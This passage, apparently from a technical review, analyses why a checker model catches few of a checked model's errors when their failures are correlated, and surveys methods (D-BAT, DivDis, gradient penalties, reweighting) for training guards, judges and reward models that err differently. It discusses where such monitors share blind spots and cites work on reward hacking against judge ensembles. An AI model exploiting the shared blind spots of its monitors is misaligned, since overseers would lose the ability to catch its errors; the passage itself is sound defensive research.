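Developers now use the method on the software that runs language models. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of bugs in this software, describes tests that compare outputs across devices, across functions within one library and across libraries. Tests of the library vLLM often use the outputs of another library, Transformers, as the reference. But vLLM is built on Transformers, so a bug in the shared code could affect both sets of outputs.

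Differential testing needs a second implementation, as *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes in its review of the field, and language models make one easy to obtain. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) presents a way to choose among several programs that one language model has written for the same task. The method runs them on the same inputs and takes agreement as a sign that they are probably correct. The justification assumes that each program is an independent attempt, which is doubtful because Nogueira and colleagues gained little by voting among programs from one model. If most of the programs contain the same mistake, choosing by agreement will favour a wrong one.

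*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses accepted programs to check one another's outputs. A language model generates test inputs for a programming problem, and a program already accepted as a solution supplies the expected outputs. The other accepted programs then run the same inputs, and the audit drops any test on which they don't all finish and agree. The paper calls the surviving tests only "panel-confirmed", because accepted programs may share hidden defects. A wrong output stays in the test set if every program produces it.

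### What a disagreement rate reveals

Suppose two classifiers, f and g, have error rates e_f and e_g and disagree on a share d of inputs. Let s be the share on which both give the same wrong answer, and w the share on which they give different wrong answers. Then

e_f + e_g = d + w + 2s.

Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, and both are wrong in the disagreements counted by w. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate d, so at least one classifier is wrong on d/2 of inputs or more. Disagreement gives no upper limit on the error rates, because two classifiers that always give the same wrong answer never disagree.

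The table shows 1,000 inputs to a yes-or-no task, so w is zero.

| | Inputs | Do f and g disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 930 | No |
| Only f wrong | 10 | Yes |
| Only g wrong | 10 | Yes |
| Both wrong | 50 | No |

Classifiers f and g disagree on 2% of the 1,000 inputs. Each is wrong on 6%, including 5% where both give the same wrong answer, which comparing them can't reveal. A developer who assumed independent errors and equal error rates would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.02 and estimate that each is wrong on about 1%. That estimate would be correct if both classifiers were right on the 50 inputs where they share an error, and they would still disagree on 2%. Collecting more unlabelled inputs would give a more precise disagreement rate but wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. When g is used to check f, it catches only 10 of f's 60 errors, so its coverage is 17%.

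### When disagreement between training runs matches the error rate

Sometimes disagreement does estimate accuracy well. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and settings. If both networks have error rate ε, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to 2ε of them. In practice, they disagreed on about ε. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When they also had separate training data, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. (The error rates are high because the researchers used only 10,000 training images.)

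Their explanation relies on calibration. The networks that a training recipe could produce are calibrated as a group if, among images that a share q of them put in some class, a share q belong to it. Suppose 80% of the networks label certain images "cat" and 20% label them "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the group is calibrated, 80% of these images show cats and 20% show dogs. A random network has a 20% chance of mislabeling each cat and an 80% chance of mislabeling each dog, so its expected error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The same holds for any split, so the average disagreement rate equals the average error rate.

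Calibration rules out errors that every training run makes, which are the errors that matter most here. If every network labels an image "cat", then q is 1, and calibration requires all such images to be cats.

Nor does an accurate estimate mean that the two networks are good checkers for each other. If e_f, e_g and d all equal ε, the earlier equation becomes

ε = w + 2s.

On a yes-or-no task, s is then half of ε, so g misses half of f's errors. With more classes, g is wrong on at least half of the inputs that f gets wrong. Jordan's figure of about 62% for CIFAR-10 is consistent with this.

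The equality between disagreement and error rate can fail on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on only one type of image, then tested them on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate in most combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

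Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on “Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement”*, found that calibration got worse as networks disagreed more, even on familiar data. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a developer would most want it. They also called the approach circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

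### Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a new kind of data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found nearly the same line when they plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on the two kinds of data. This pattern doesn't depend on calibration or a common architecture.

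A developer can therefore measure agreement on both kinds of data and fit a line without labelling any of the new data. Applying the line to each network's known accuracy on familiar data gives a prediction of its accuracy on the new data. (Baek and colleagues first convert the percentages to a probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.) For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce ImageNet's test set, their published lines give the following for a network that is 76% accurate on ImageNet:

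| | Slope | Intercept | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to agreement, no new labels | 0.972 | −0.274 | 66% |
| Line fitted to accuracy, with new labels | 0.946 | −0.309 | 64% |

On datasets where the pattern held, the predictions were off by at most two percentage points on average. The pattern did not hold for a set of cancer-tissue images or a set of wildlife-camera images. The points for accuracy were scattered on both, but so were the points for agreement, and a developer could notice the scatter in agreement without any labels. The two lines also matched only for neural networks. Linear models and random forests, for example, had different lines for agreement and accuracy.

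This pattern has been observed and is useful, but nobody has proved that it must hold for the next dataset. A change that misled all the networks in the same way could lower their accuracy without lowering their agreement. For example, two networks that both flag requests containing an alarming word will agree whether or not the word still indicates harm. A developer using g to check f's individual outputs also needs to know which of the agreed answers are wrong, and even an accurate estimate of the overall error rate doesn't identify them.

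### What happens when developers repair only the disagreements

Suppose f and g each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs to a yes-or-no task, and both fail on 100 of them. Developers examine disagreements and correct whichever network was wrong. In the table, we assume that each correction fixes only the intended failure and causes no new ones.

| | Before repair | 80% of disagreements repaired | All repaired |
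|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's failure rate | 1% | 0.28% | 0.1% |
| Disagreement rate | 1.8% | 0.36% | 0% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Correlation between failures (phi) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Share of f's failures that g catches | 90% | 64% | 0% |

As in Popov and Littlewood's model of back-to-back testing, the repairs improve each network but not the pair. They remove only the unshared errors, so the surviving errors are more correlated than the original ones. By the end, the networks never disagree, so g no longer detects any errors, even though the agreement might look like success.

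Repair can work better than this if shared and unshared failures have the same cause. Susan Brilliant and John Knight modelled that case in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). Suppose a fault makes a program fail on a share p of inputs, and on a share r of those failures the other program gives the same wrong output. With a perfect oracle, finding the fault takes 1/p tests on average. With comparison alone, it takes at most

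1 / ((1 − r)p).

If half of the failures overlap, finding the fault by comparison takes up to twice as long as with a perfect oracle. If 98% overlap, it takes up to 50 times as long, and if all of them do, comparison never finds the fault. Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparison is nearly as good as a perfect oracle unless the overlapping fraction is very close to 1. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, faults in different programs often caused some of the same failures, but very rarely exactly the same set.

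Their model assumes that once a fault is found, it is completely fixed, including the failures it causes that comparison can't reveal. That is reasonable for a program, where correcting a line of code corrects it for every input. Retraining a network on a few exposed failures might not fix hidden ones with the same cause, so the real effect probably lies between this model's result and the table's.

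Repairing networks can also create shared errors if people don't decide which network was wrong. Pei and colleagues retrained their digit classifiers on 100 altered images, using the majority answer of the three networks as the label. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with other kinds of added images, so most of the labels were presumably right. But whenever two networks made the same mistake, the third would have learned it from the majority label.

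### Looking for errors among the agreed cases

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree. In the earlier example with 2% disagreement, f and g agree on 980 of 1,000 inputs and are wrong on 50 of those, or 5.1%. A random sample of 58 agreed cases would have a 95% chance of containing at least one shared error. A sample of 300 would contain about 15, enough to put the rate between roughly 3% and 8%. Multiplying the sample's error rate by the share of inputs on which the models agree estimates how often they are wrong together. The labellers should not see the models' answers, which could influence them.

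Small samples work well only when shared errors are fairly common, because finding rare ones takes about as many labels as directly testing for a low joint failure rate. Developers may find rare errors sooner by sampling more from the kinds of input they suspect are difficult, though they then need to reweight the results.

Metamorphic testing needs no labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. For instance, slightly darkening a picture of a stop sign shouldn't make a detector miss the sign. Such tests can reveal errors that f and g share. If both detect the sign in the original picture and miss it in the darker one, they agree on both pictures, but each violates the expected relation between its two outputs. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026),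 testing that relies on exact expected outputs often doesn't suit language models, which makes checking relations between outputs attractive.

In an early experiment, also published in Knight's 1987 report, Paul Ammann and Knight took inputs on which the missile-defence programs failed and moved each radar point by 0.01, a change too small to matter for the task. How often the failure disappeared depended on the fault. For four of seven faults, it practically always did, so comparing the two outputs would have exposed the fault. For another, the program still failed 98% of the time. Likewise, a network that misses a sign in both the original and the darker picture satisfies the relation. The relation itself can also be wrong, since a large enough change may alter the correct answer.

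A developer can also get the expected answers from a different method. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested language models that explain why a decision-making program chose an action. They checked the explanations using probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probabilities of outcomes from a mathematical model of the environment. Across seven environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a one-billion-parameter model did worse than random answers. The model checker shares no training data with the language models, so a misconception common to all three would still show up as a failure. But it requires an exact model of the environment, which developers don't have for tasks such as recognising a stop sign. For those tasks, they have to rely on relations between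 outputs and on people labelling some of the cases where the networks agree.

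## Can a checker be trained to make different errors from the model it checks?

Often the checked model f is already finished, perhaps by another company, and a developer can train only the checker g. The goal is for g to be right where f is wrong. It must also stay accurate elsewhere, because every mistake g makes on an input that f gets right is a false alarm.

Most methods for making networks err differently come from research on ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Ensemble researchers can retrain every network, and they judge the result by the accuracy of the average. A checker has to be useful by itself, and the model it checks is frozen, so most of these methods need some adapting.

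### Why more disagreement is not enough

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how disagreement helps an ensemble that predicts a number. Let Vᵢ be the output of network i, V̄ the average output and y the correct value. Then

(V̄ − y)² = average of (Vᵢ − y)² − average of (Vᵢ − V̄)².

When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its squared error is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. This follows from expanding the squares and holds on every input. Disagreement is an attractive training target because it can be measured without labels. But as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, more disagreement is sure to help only if the members' own errors don't grow.

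| g's output | Average squared error | Disagreement | Squared error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 52 | 16 | 36 |

The last row has the most disagreement and the worst ensemble. The ensemble is best when g is 8, where the two errors cancel, but a developer who wants a checker would prefer a g of 10.

On a yes-or-no task, the earlier equation for the disagreement rate d gives a shared error rate of

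s = (e_f + e_g − d) / 2.

Since e_f is fixed, shared errors become rarer only if training raises the disagreement rate d by more than it raises g's error rate. Suppose f fails on 100 of 1,000 inputs, g fails on 50, and both fail on 25. They disagree on 100 inputs, and g catches 75% of f's failures. One training method might make g wrong on another 100 inputs that f gets right. Disagreements would double to 200 and false alarms would rise from 25 to 125, but g would still catch only 75% of f's failures. A better method might move 20 of g's errors from inputs f gets wrong to inputs f gets right. Disagreements would rise only to 140, but g would catch 95% of f's failures.

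### Different data and negative correlation learning

The least demanding method is to train g on different data, which requires no access to f. If the new data come from the same source, the benefit seems to be larger when data are scarce. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to predict deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 patient visits, networks trained on separate random resamples had an average error correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for networks that differed only in their seeds. With more than a million visits, the correlation was 0.9 for both groups.

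Krogh and Vedelsby found that training networks on different subsets of the data does not reliably make an ensemble more accurate. They trained five networks from a set of 200 examples, holding out a different 40 from each. The ensemble was no more accurate than one whose networks were all trained on all 200. In other set-ups, holding out examples sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

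Liu and Yao's *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) put disagreement into the training loss. In this method, each network minimises

(Vᵢ − y)² − λ(Vᵢ − V̄)²,

where λ sets how much disagreement counts. If λ is 1, the average of these losses is the ensemble's squared error, by Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* points out that the ensemble then trains as one big model with nothing to stop it from fitting noise.

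To adapt this to a frozen f, add the two networks' losses and drop the terms g can't change. That leaves

(g − y)² − (λ/2)(g − f)²,

which is smallest at g = (2y − λf)/(2 − λ). With λ = 1, y = 10 and f = 12, g should output 8. So g learns to be wrong by the same amount as f in the opposite direction, which suits an ensemble better than a checker. If λ is above 2, there is no best output, and the loss keeps falling as g moves away from f.

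A more basic problem is that the loss uses only labelled training inputs. For any λ below 2, the best g outputs the correct value wherever f does. Large networks often fit nearly all of their training data, so g would learn almost nothing from this loss about where f fails on new inputs.

Ross and colleagues' experiments show that the results are sensitive to λ. With two networks and 1,000 patient visits, small values of λ had the same effect as changing the seed. Training produced different but useful networks only in a narrow range around λ = 1. Above that range, one network predicted death for every patient and the other for none. Neither network was useful, even though their errors had a correlation of −1, the lowest possible.

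Networks trained together can also disagree without learning anything different. If two networks compute the same function, adding 5 to one output and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the average unchanged but raises the disagreement from 0 to 25. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that this kind of behaviour badly damages accuracy on new data. Freezing f prevents it, because f can't shift to compensate for g.

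### Disagreeing on unlabelled inputs

Two methods from 2022 ask for disagreement only on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which already has the structure a checker needs. They train one model in the ordinary way, freeze it, and then train another against it, because training both at once proved unstable. With f as the frozen model, g minimises

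loss on labelled inputs + α × average over unlabelled inputs of −ln(p_f(1 − p_g) + (1 − p_f)p_g),

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that f and g give to "yes". The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. When both models give "yes" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If g lowers its probability to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

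A guard f might flag any request with an alarming word because, in its training data, such words always came with harmful intent. The developer collects unlabelled requests in which the word and the intent don't match. For a harmless question about killing a computer process, f outputs "harmful", so the penalty for agreeing with f pushes g towards "harmless". If g also relied on the word, it would incur the penalty on every such request. If it relied on intent, it would fit the labels and avoid the penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two yes-or-no cues, g will switch to the cue f doesn't use, provided the unlabelled inputs contain the combinations of cues missing from the training data.

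The D-BAT experiments used images in which an easy cue and a hard one were perfectly correlated during training. At test time, the label followed the hard cue and the easy one was random. The experiments also used three natural datasets. The table gives accuracy on the test images for the better of the two D-BAT models. It leaves out one natural dataset, which was tested with only one kind of unlabelled images.

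| Test images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (label follows shape) | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit beside clothing (label follows clothing) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit beside vehicle (label follows vehicle) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour scans from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
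| Household objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

(For the coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier test with only five digits, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%.)

These accuracies also limit how often the two models can fail together. On the clothing images, the ordinary model is wrong 47.1% of the time and the D-BAT model 5.2%. Even if the ordinary model shared all of the D-BAT model's errors, the D-BAT model would still be right on 89% of the images that the ordinary model gets wrong. This minimum is only 47% for the vehicle images, and 16% if the unlabelled images show frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. It is close to zero for household objects.

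Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that disagreement doesn't prove that two models use different cues. If g always outputs the opposite of f on the unlabelled inputs, it disagrees completely while reading the same cue. Their method, DivDis, therefore aims for answers that are statistically independent. It penalises mutual information, a measure of how much one model's answer reveals about the other's:

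I(f; g) = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

summed over the possible answers a from f and b from g. Suppose the four combinations of word and intent are equally common among the unlabelled requests. If f follows the word and g follows the intent, every pair of answers has a probability of ¼, so I is zero. If g copies f or always contradicts it, I is ln 2, or 0.69.

Lee and colleagues train several output layers on top of one shared network. For a frozen f, a developer could record f's answers on the unlabelled inputs and train a separate g to minimise

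loss on labelled inputs + λ₁ I(f; g) + λ₂ (distance between g's share of "yes" answers and the expected share).

The last term prevents g from giving every input the same answer, which would make I zero. Using a separate network seems wise, since CLIP repeated more of ResNet18's errors when it used ResNet18's features.

Lee and colleagues' hardest test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. They removed every mismatched picture from the training data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks.

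These figures are for the better of the two models. Lee and colleagues picked it using labels for 16 pictures on which the models disagreed. Someone training a checker also needs such labels. If f already relies on intent, both D-BAT and DivDis will steer g towards relying on the alarming word, and most of the disagreements will be g's mistakes.

### The unlabelled inputs have to separate the cues

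Neither loss suits a plain sample of the inputs that f receives in use, because two accurate models should agree on most of them even if their failures are independent. If f is right on 99% of these inputs, a g that always contradicted f would be wrong on 99%. With DivDis, when word and intent agree on 99% of requests and half of the requests are harmful, a g that reads intent perfectly still matches f on 99% of them. The mutual information is then 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a copy of f, so DivDis penalizes an ideal checker almost as much as a copy.

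So a developer has to find inputs on which the cues disagree, which usually requires some idea of f's shortcut. *UNMASK* might help, since it can propose surface patterns from unlabelled text. A developer could run its tests on a large pool of requests to find those with an alarming word and those without. The search would have to include unusual sources, because the word and the intent rarely occur apart in ordinary requests.

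The choice of unlabelled inputs can also create a new shortcut. If they all come from a website with distinctive formatting, g can match the labels on normal text and contradict f wherever that formatting appears, without learning anything about intent. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling labelled and unlabelled inputs apart is easier than learning another cue. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found both methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

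Later methods are designed to relax this requirement. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) criticises the earlier approach for the computation it requires and its need for unlabelled inputs that are clearly different from the training data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also addresses perfectly correlated cues, but encourages selective disagreement between models. This suits checking better, since a good checker should disagree with f on only a few inputs.

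### Penalising similar gradients

A network's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each number in the input changes slightly, so it gives some indication of which features the network uses. Ross and colleagues train networks to have perpendicular gradients. With f frozen, g would minimise

loss on labelled inputs + λ × average of cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)),

where cos² is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. When it is 0, tiny random changes to the input cause uncorrelated changes in the two outputs. The method needs no unlabelled data, but it does need f's gradients, which a developer can't normally get from a commercial model.

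In the earlier example of two networks that flag harmful requests, the first network, f, has weights of 1.7 for the alarming word and 0.4 for the intent. The second network, which failed on the same requests, has weights of 1.2 and 0.9, and the cos² between the two is 0.84. If g instead has weights of −0.4 and 1.7, its cos² with f is zero.

| Request | Score from f | Score from the perpendicular g |
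|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful, without the word | −4.7 | +2.9 |
| Harmless, with the word | +4.7 | −2.9 |
| Harmless, without the word | −5.5 | −0.5 |

The perpendicular g is right every time, though only by a small margin on the two kinds of request that appear in the training data. Reversing the signs of its weights would also give a cos² of zero, but the labels rule that out.

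Ross and colleagues report how correlated their networks' errors were on new data, which is unusual. In one set of experiments, they trained on the half of each dataset nearest its centre and tested on the rest. The table compares networks that differ only in their seeds with networks trained using the gradient penalty. The AUROC values are for the whole ensemble.

| Dataset | Error correlation, new seeds | Error correlation, penalty | AUROC, new seeds | AUROC, penalty |
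|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

This is encouraging, because the errors became much less correlated without hurting the ensemble's performance. But each network had only one hidden layer of 256 units. The penalty also had less effect with more data. In the intensive-care task, it lowered the error correlation from 0.8 to 0.1 with 1,000 visits and raised AUROC from 0.684 to 0.711. With over a million visits, the correlation fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, and AUROC stayed at 0.750. Tuning for accuracy had selected the weakest penalty available, so this result doesn't show what a stronger one would do.

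Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (*Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 2021) used a related penalty to train models on images made of four pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. They then tested whether the models could predict the label from each picture when the other three were random.

| Informative picture | 32 models, new seeds | 32 models, gradient penalty | Trained with only this picture informative |
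|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Animal or vehicle photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Each figure is for the best of the 32 models on that test. With ordinary training, all 32 relied only on the handwritten digit, whatever the seed. Training with the penalty produced models that relied on each of the four pictures, but a single g trained against f would probably learn to use only one picture besides the one f uses. Developers might need several checkers and outside information to pick the useful ones.

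With just two models, the method may not find the other cue. Lee and colleagues' own implementation of it reached 33.4% on the perfectly correlated Waterbirds data, no better than ordinary training. Images also allow trivial solutions, because they contain thousands of pixel values and g's gradient can differ from f's in directions along which real images never vary. Ross and colleagues suggest comparing gradients only along realistic directions, which requires a model of those directions.

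A developer who knows which cue to avoid can remove it from g's input instead. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) did this with images whose tint predicted the label in training but not in testing. One network saw only outlines, so it couldn't easily use the tint. Another, which relied on texture, was 42% more accurate on the test when the two networks provided labels for each other on unlabelled images than when it trained on its own labels. Averaging separately trained networks didn't help. If f is frozen, a developer can use only the restricted input from this method, because a g trained on f's labels could learn f's mistakes.

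### Extra weight on the checked model's errors

If a developer has labelled examples of f's failures, g can train on them directly. It minimises

Σ wᵢ × loss(g(xᵢ), yᵢ), where wᵢ = β if f is wrong on xᵢ and 1 otherwise.

Suppose f is wrong on 100 of 10,000 labelled inputs. With β = 50, those 100 inputs make up 34% of the total weight instead of 1%. The weighting targets the share of f's failures that g misses, which is what a checker's user cares about, and it requires only f's answers.

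AdaBoost, an older ensemble method, similarly trains each new model with more weight on the examples its predecessors got wrong. In Ross and colleagues' largest intensive-care test, the AdaBoost networks had an average error correlation of about zero, and their ensemble's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.750 for an ensemble of networks trained from different random seeds. With only 1,000 visits, however, the correlation was 0.6 and AdaBoost's AUROC was slightly lower than that of the random-seed ensemble. These AUROC figures are for whole ensembles, and a network trained mostly on another's mistakes may be a poor checker on its own.

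Reweighting cannot help when the cues are perfectly correlated, because f makes no errors on such data to reweight. Lee and colleagues showed this with Just Train Twice, a 2021 method that retrains a model with extra weight on an earlier model's errors. On images that paired a digit with a vehicle, Just Train Twice did no better than guessing when the two were perfectly correlated, whereas DivDis exceeded 75%.

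Even if the data contain exceptions to the shortcut, a large f may have memorised them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identified such exceptions by making a small fixed change to each input and checking whether the network's answer flipped. A fully trained network handles typical examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions individually, so its answers on the exceptions flip far more often. Kumar applied this test to the original Waterbirds data, which include some mismatched pictures, and used the results to rebalance the training set. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with labels that identify the exceptions. A developer could run the same test on a frozen f and use the results to train g, but would need f's training data.

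Wrong labels are a bigger problem here than in ordinary training. If f is really wrong on 1% of inputs and another 1% have wrong labels, about half of f's apparent errors are correct answers. Multiplying the weight of all the apparent errors by 50 teaches g the wrong answers for that half. f's apparent errors are therefore worth rechecking by hand before they are given extra weight.

Training on exceptions can also reduce accuracy on typical inputs, which for a checker means more false alarms. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on data with increasing shares of examples in which a usual cue misleads. Both got better at handling kinds of misleading cues they hadn't been trained on, but worse on ordinary examples.

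### Large networks pay for forced disagreement

The strongest evidence against diversity penalties comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles with four kinds of loss that encouraged or discouraged different predictions on the training data. Encouraging differences improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles where they tried it, but it harmed 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with moderate encouragement and 70.2% with strong encouragement.

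Abe and colleagues explain that large networks are usually right and confident. A penalty that created disagreement only on wrong predictions would have to identify those predictions, so it would already be an error detector. In their experiments, most of the predictions that became more varied were ones an ordinary ensemble would have got right. The argument is stronger for a checker. Suppose f fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a penalty changes g's answer on a random 1% of all inputs. About 99 of those 100 changes would fall where f is right, and about one where f is wrong.

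These experiments don't answer the question for checkers, though, because they measure the accuracy of averaged predictions. Abe and colleagues also combined separately trained networks of different designs, and found that using stronger networks helped much more than using more varied ones. But a stronger network can be a worse checker if its failures are more correlated with those of the model it checks. Suppose f fails on 1% of inputs. If g also fails on 1% and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, g catches about 50% of f's failures. A weaker g that fails on 3%, with a correlation of 0.2, catches about 63%, but it raises false alarms on 2.6% of inputs instead of 0.5%.

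The study also did not test penalties on gradients or internal features. D-BAT and DivDis avoid part of the problem by training models to disagree only on separate, unlabelled inputs. In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, D-BAT lowered ensemble accuracy only from 92% to 91.2%. But Abe and colleagues note that the large gains reported by earlier papers came from small networks or additional data, and the unlabelled inputs are additional data.

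The difference in errors can also disappear on new kinds of input. In Ross and colleagues' two-dimensional examples, negative correlation learning moved the boundary between classes within the training data but didn't change how the networks behaved outside it. Similarly, D-BAT's gain on vehicles was smaller when its unlabelled images showed other things. Before relying on a low error correlation, a developer should measure it again on inputs unlike those used to create it.

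### Judges, reward models and guards

Recent work on language-model judges and reward models mostly combines or selects models, instead of training one to avoid another's errors. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of reward models that each have their own LoRA adapters resist exploitation better than ensembles that differ only in their last layer. This suggests that a g built as a new output layer on f's network cannot differ enough from f. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on answers unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues had found such shared errors even among reward models that were pretrained separately.

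Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives a long answer 8 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 6 and the judges may share a 2-point bias towards long answers. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer who trains a judge with a loss based only on those scores can't tell whether training has removed a shared error. The developer needs an outside reference, such as human labels or a program that can verify the answer.

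Afrin and Shihab show that when a stronger judge supplies the "true" quality as a reference, its random noise looks exactly like an error shared by f and g. A successful attempt to reduce the errors they share could then appear to have failed. To avoid this, the developer can use two references whose errors are independent, estimate the errors of f and g once with each reference, and take the covariance between the two sets of estimates, in which the noise cancels out. A person and an automatic verifier would be more credible as independent references than two similar language models.

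Finding a judge that already makes different errors may be easier than training one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking an agent's work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. The paper calls this overlap surprisingly low, but it doesn't prove that the judges err independently. If overlap means the share of all errors made by either judge that both made, two independent judges that were each wrong 28% of the time would also overlap by about 16%. Part of the difference between the judges' errors came from strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements in the coding tasks, and a stricter judge misses fewer failures simply because it rejects more work.

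*CoVeR* (2026) hints that training can make errors more correlated. It studied agents that search for documents in rounds, with a verifier that decides when they have found enough and another signal that can veto the decision to stop. The vetoes couldn't correct a verifier trained for the task, because it failed in the same way as the signal. When a prompted language model made the decision instead, the vetoes improved results by 1.77 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero.

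### Which methods have faced a real checked model?

| Method | What it needs from f | What other data it needs | Closest test to a checker with a frozen f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | Nothing | A new dataset | Separately trained models |
| Negative correlation learning | Outputs on labelled inputs | None | Ensembles trained together |
| D-BAT | Probabilities on unlabelled inputs | Inputs that separate the cues, a few labels | A classifier trained against a frozen one |
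| DivDis | Answers on unlabelled inputs | Inputs that separate the cues, a few labels | Output layers trained together on one network |
| Gradient penalty | Gradients | Labels to pick a useful g | Ensembles trained together |
| Extra weight on errors | Answers on labelled inputs | Labelled failures of f | A classifier retrained on an earlier one's errors |

D-BAT comes closest in form, but Pagliardini and colleagues measured the accuracy of the better model or of the ensemble, and did not report how many of the frozen model's failures the second model caught. For safety classifiers, the closest experiment is by Karne, who fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests, including indirectly worded ones, which both the guard and the model it screened had handled badly. The fine-tuning raised coverage but also caused more false alarms. Karne chose the training examples by their wording, so the experiment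 tests whether extra data helps with a known weakness and does not test any of the losses in the table.

Reviews of language-model checkers describe the same gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how often a verifier accepts its worker's actual errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which covers verifiers used in training, notes that researchers have tested many defences only offline or on a single pair of models.

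A direct test would take little compute with small models. The researcher would freeze the model f, train one checker g with the chosen method and another without it, and adjust both checkers to the same false-alarm rate. The researcher would then measure the share of f's failures that each checker misses on a kind of input absent from both the labelled and unlabelled training data. About 100 failures of f would usually be enough to tell a miss rate of 40% from one of 20%.

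## Does a checker still catch errors after the checked model improves?

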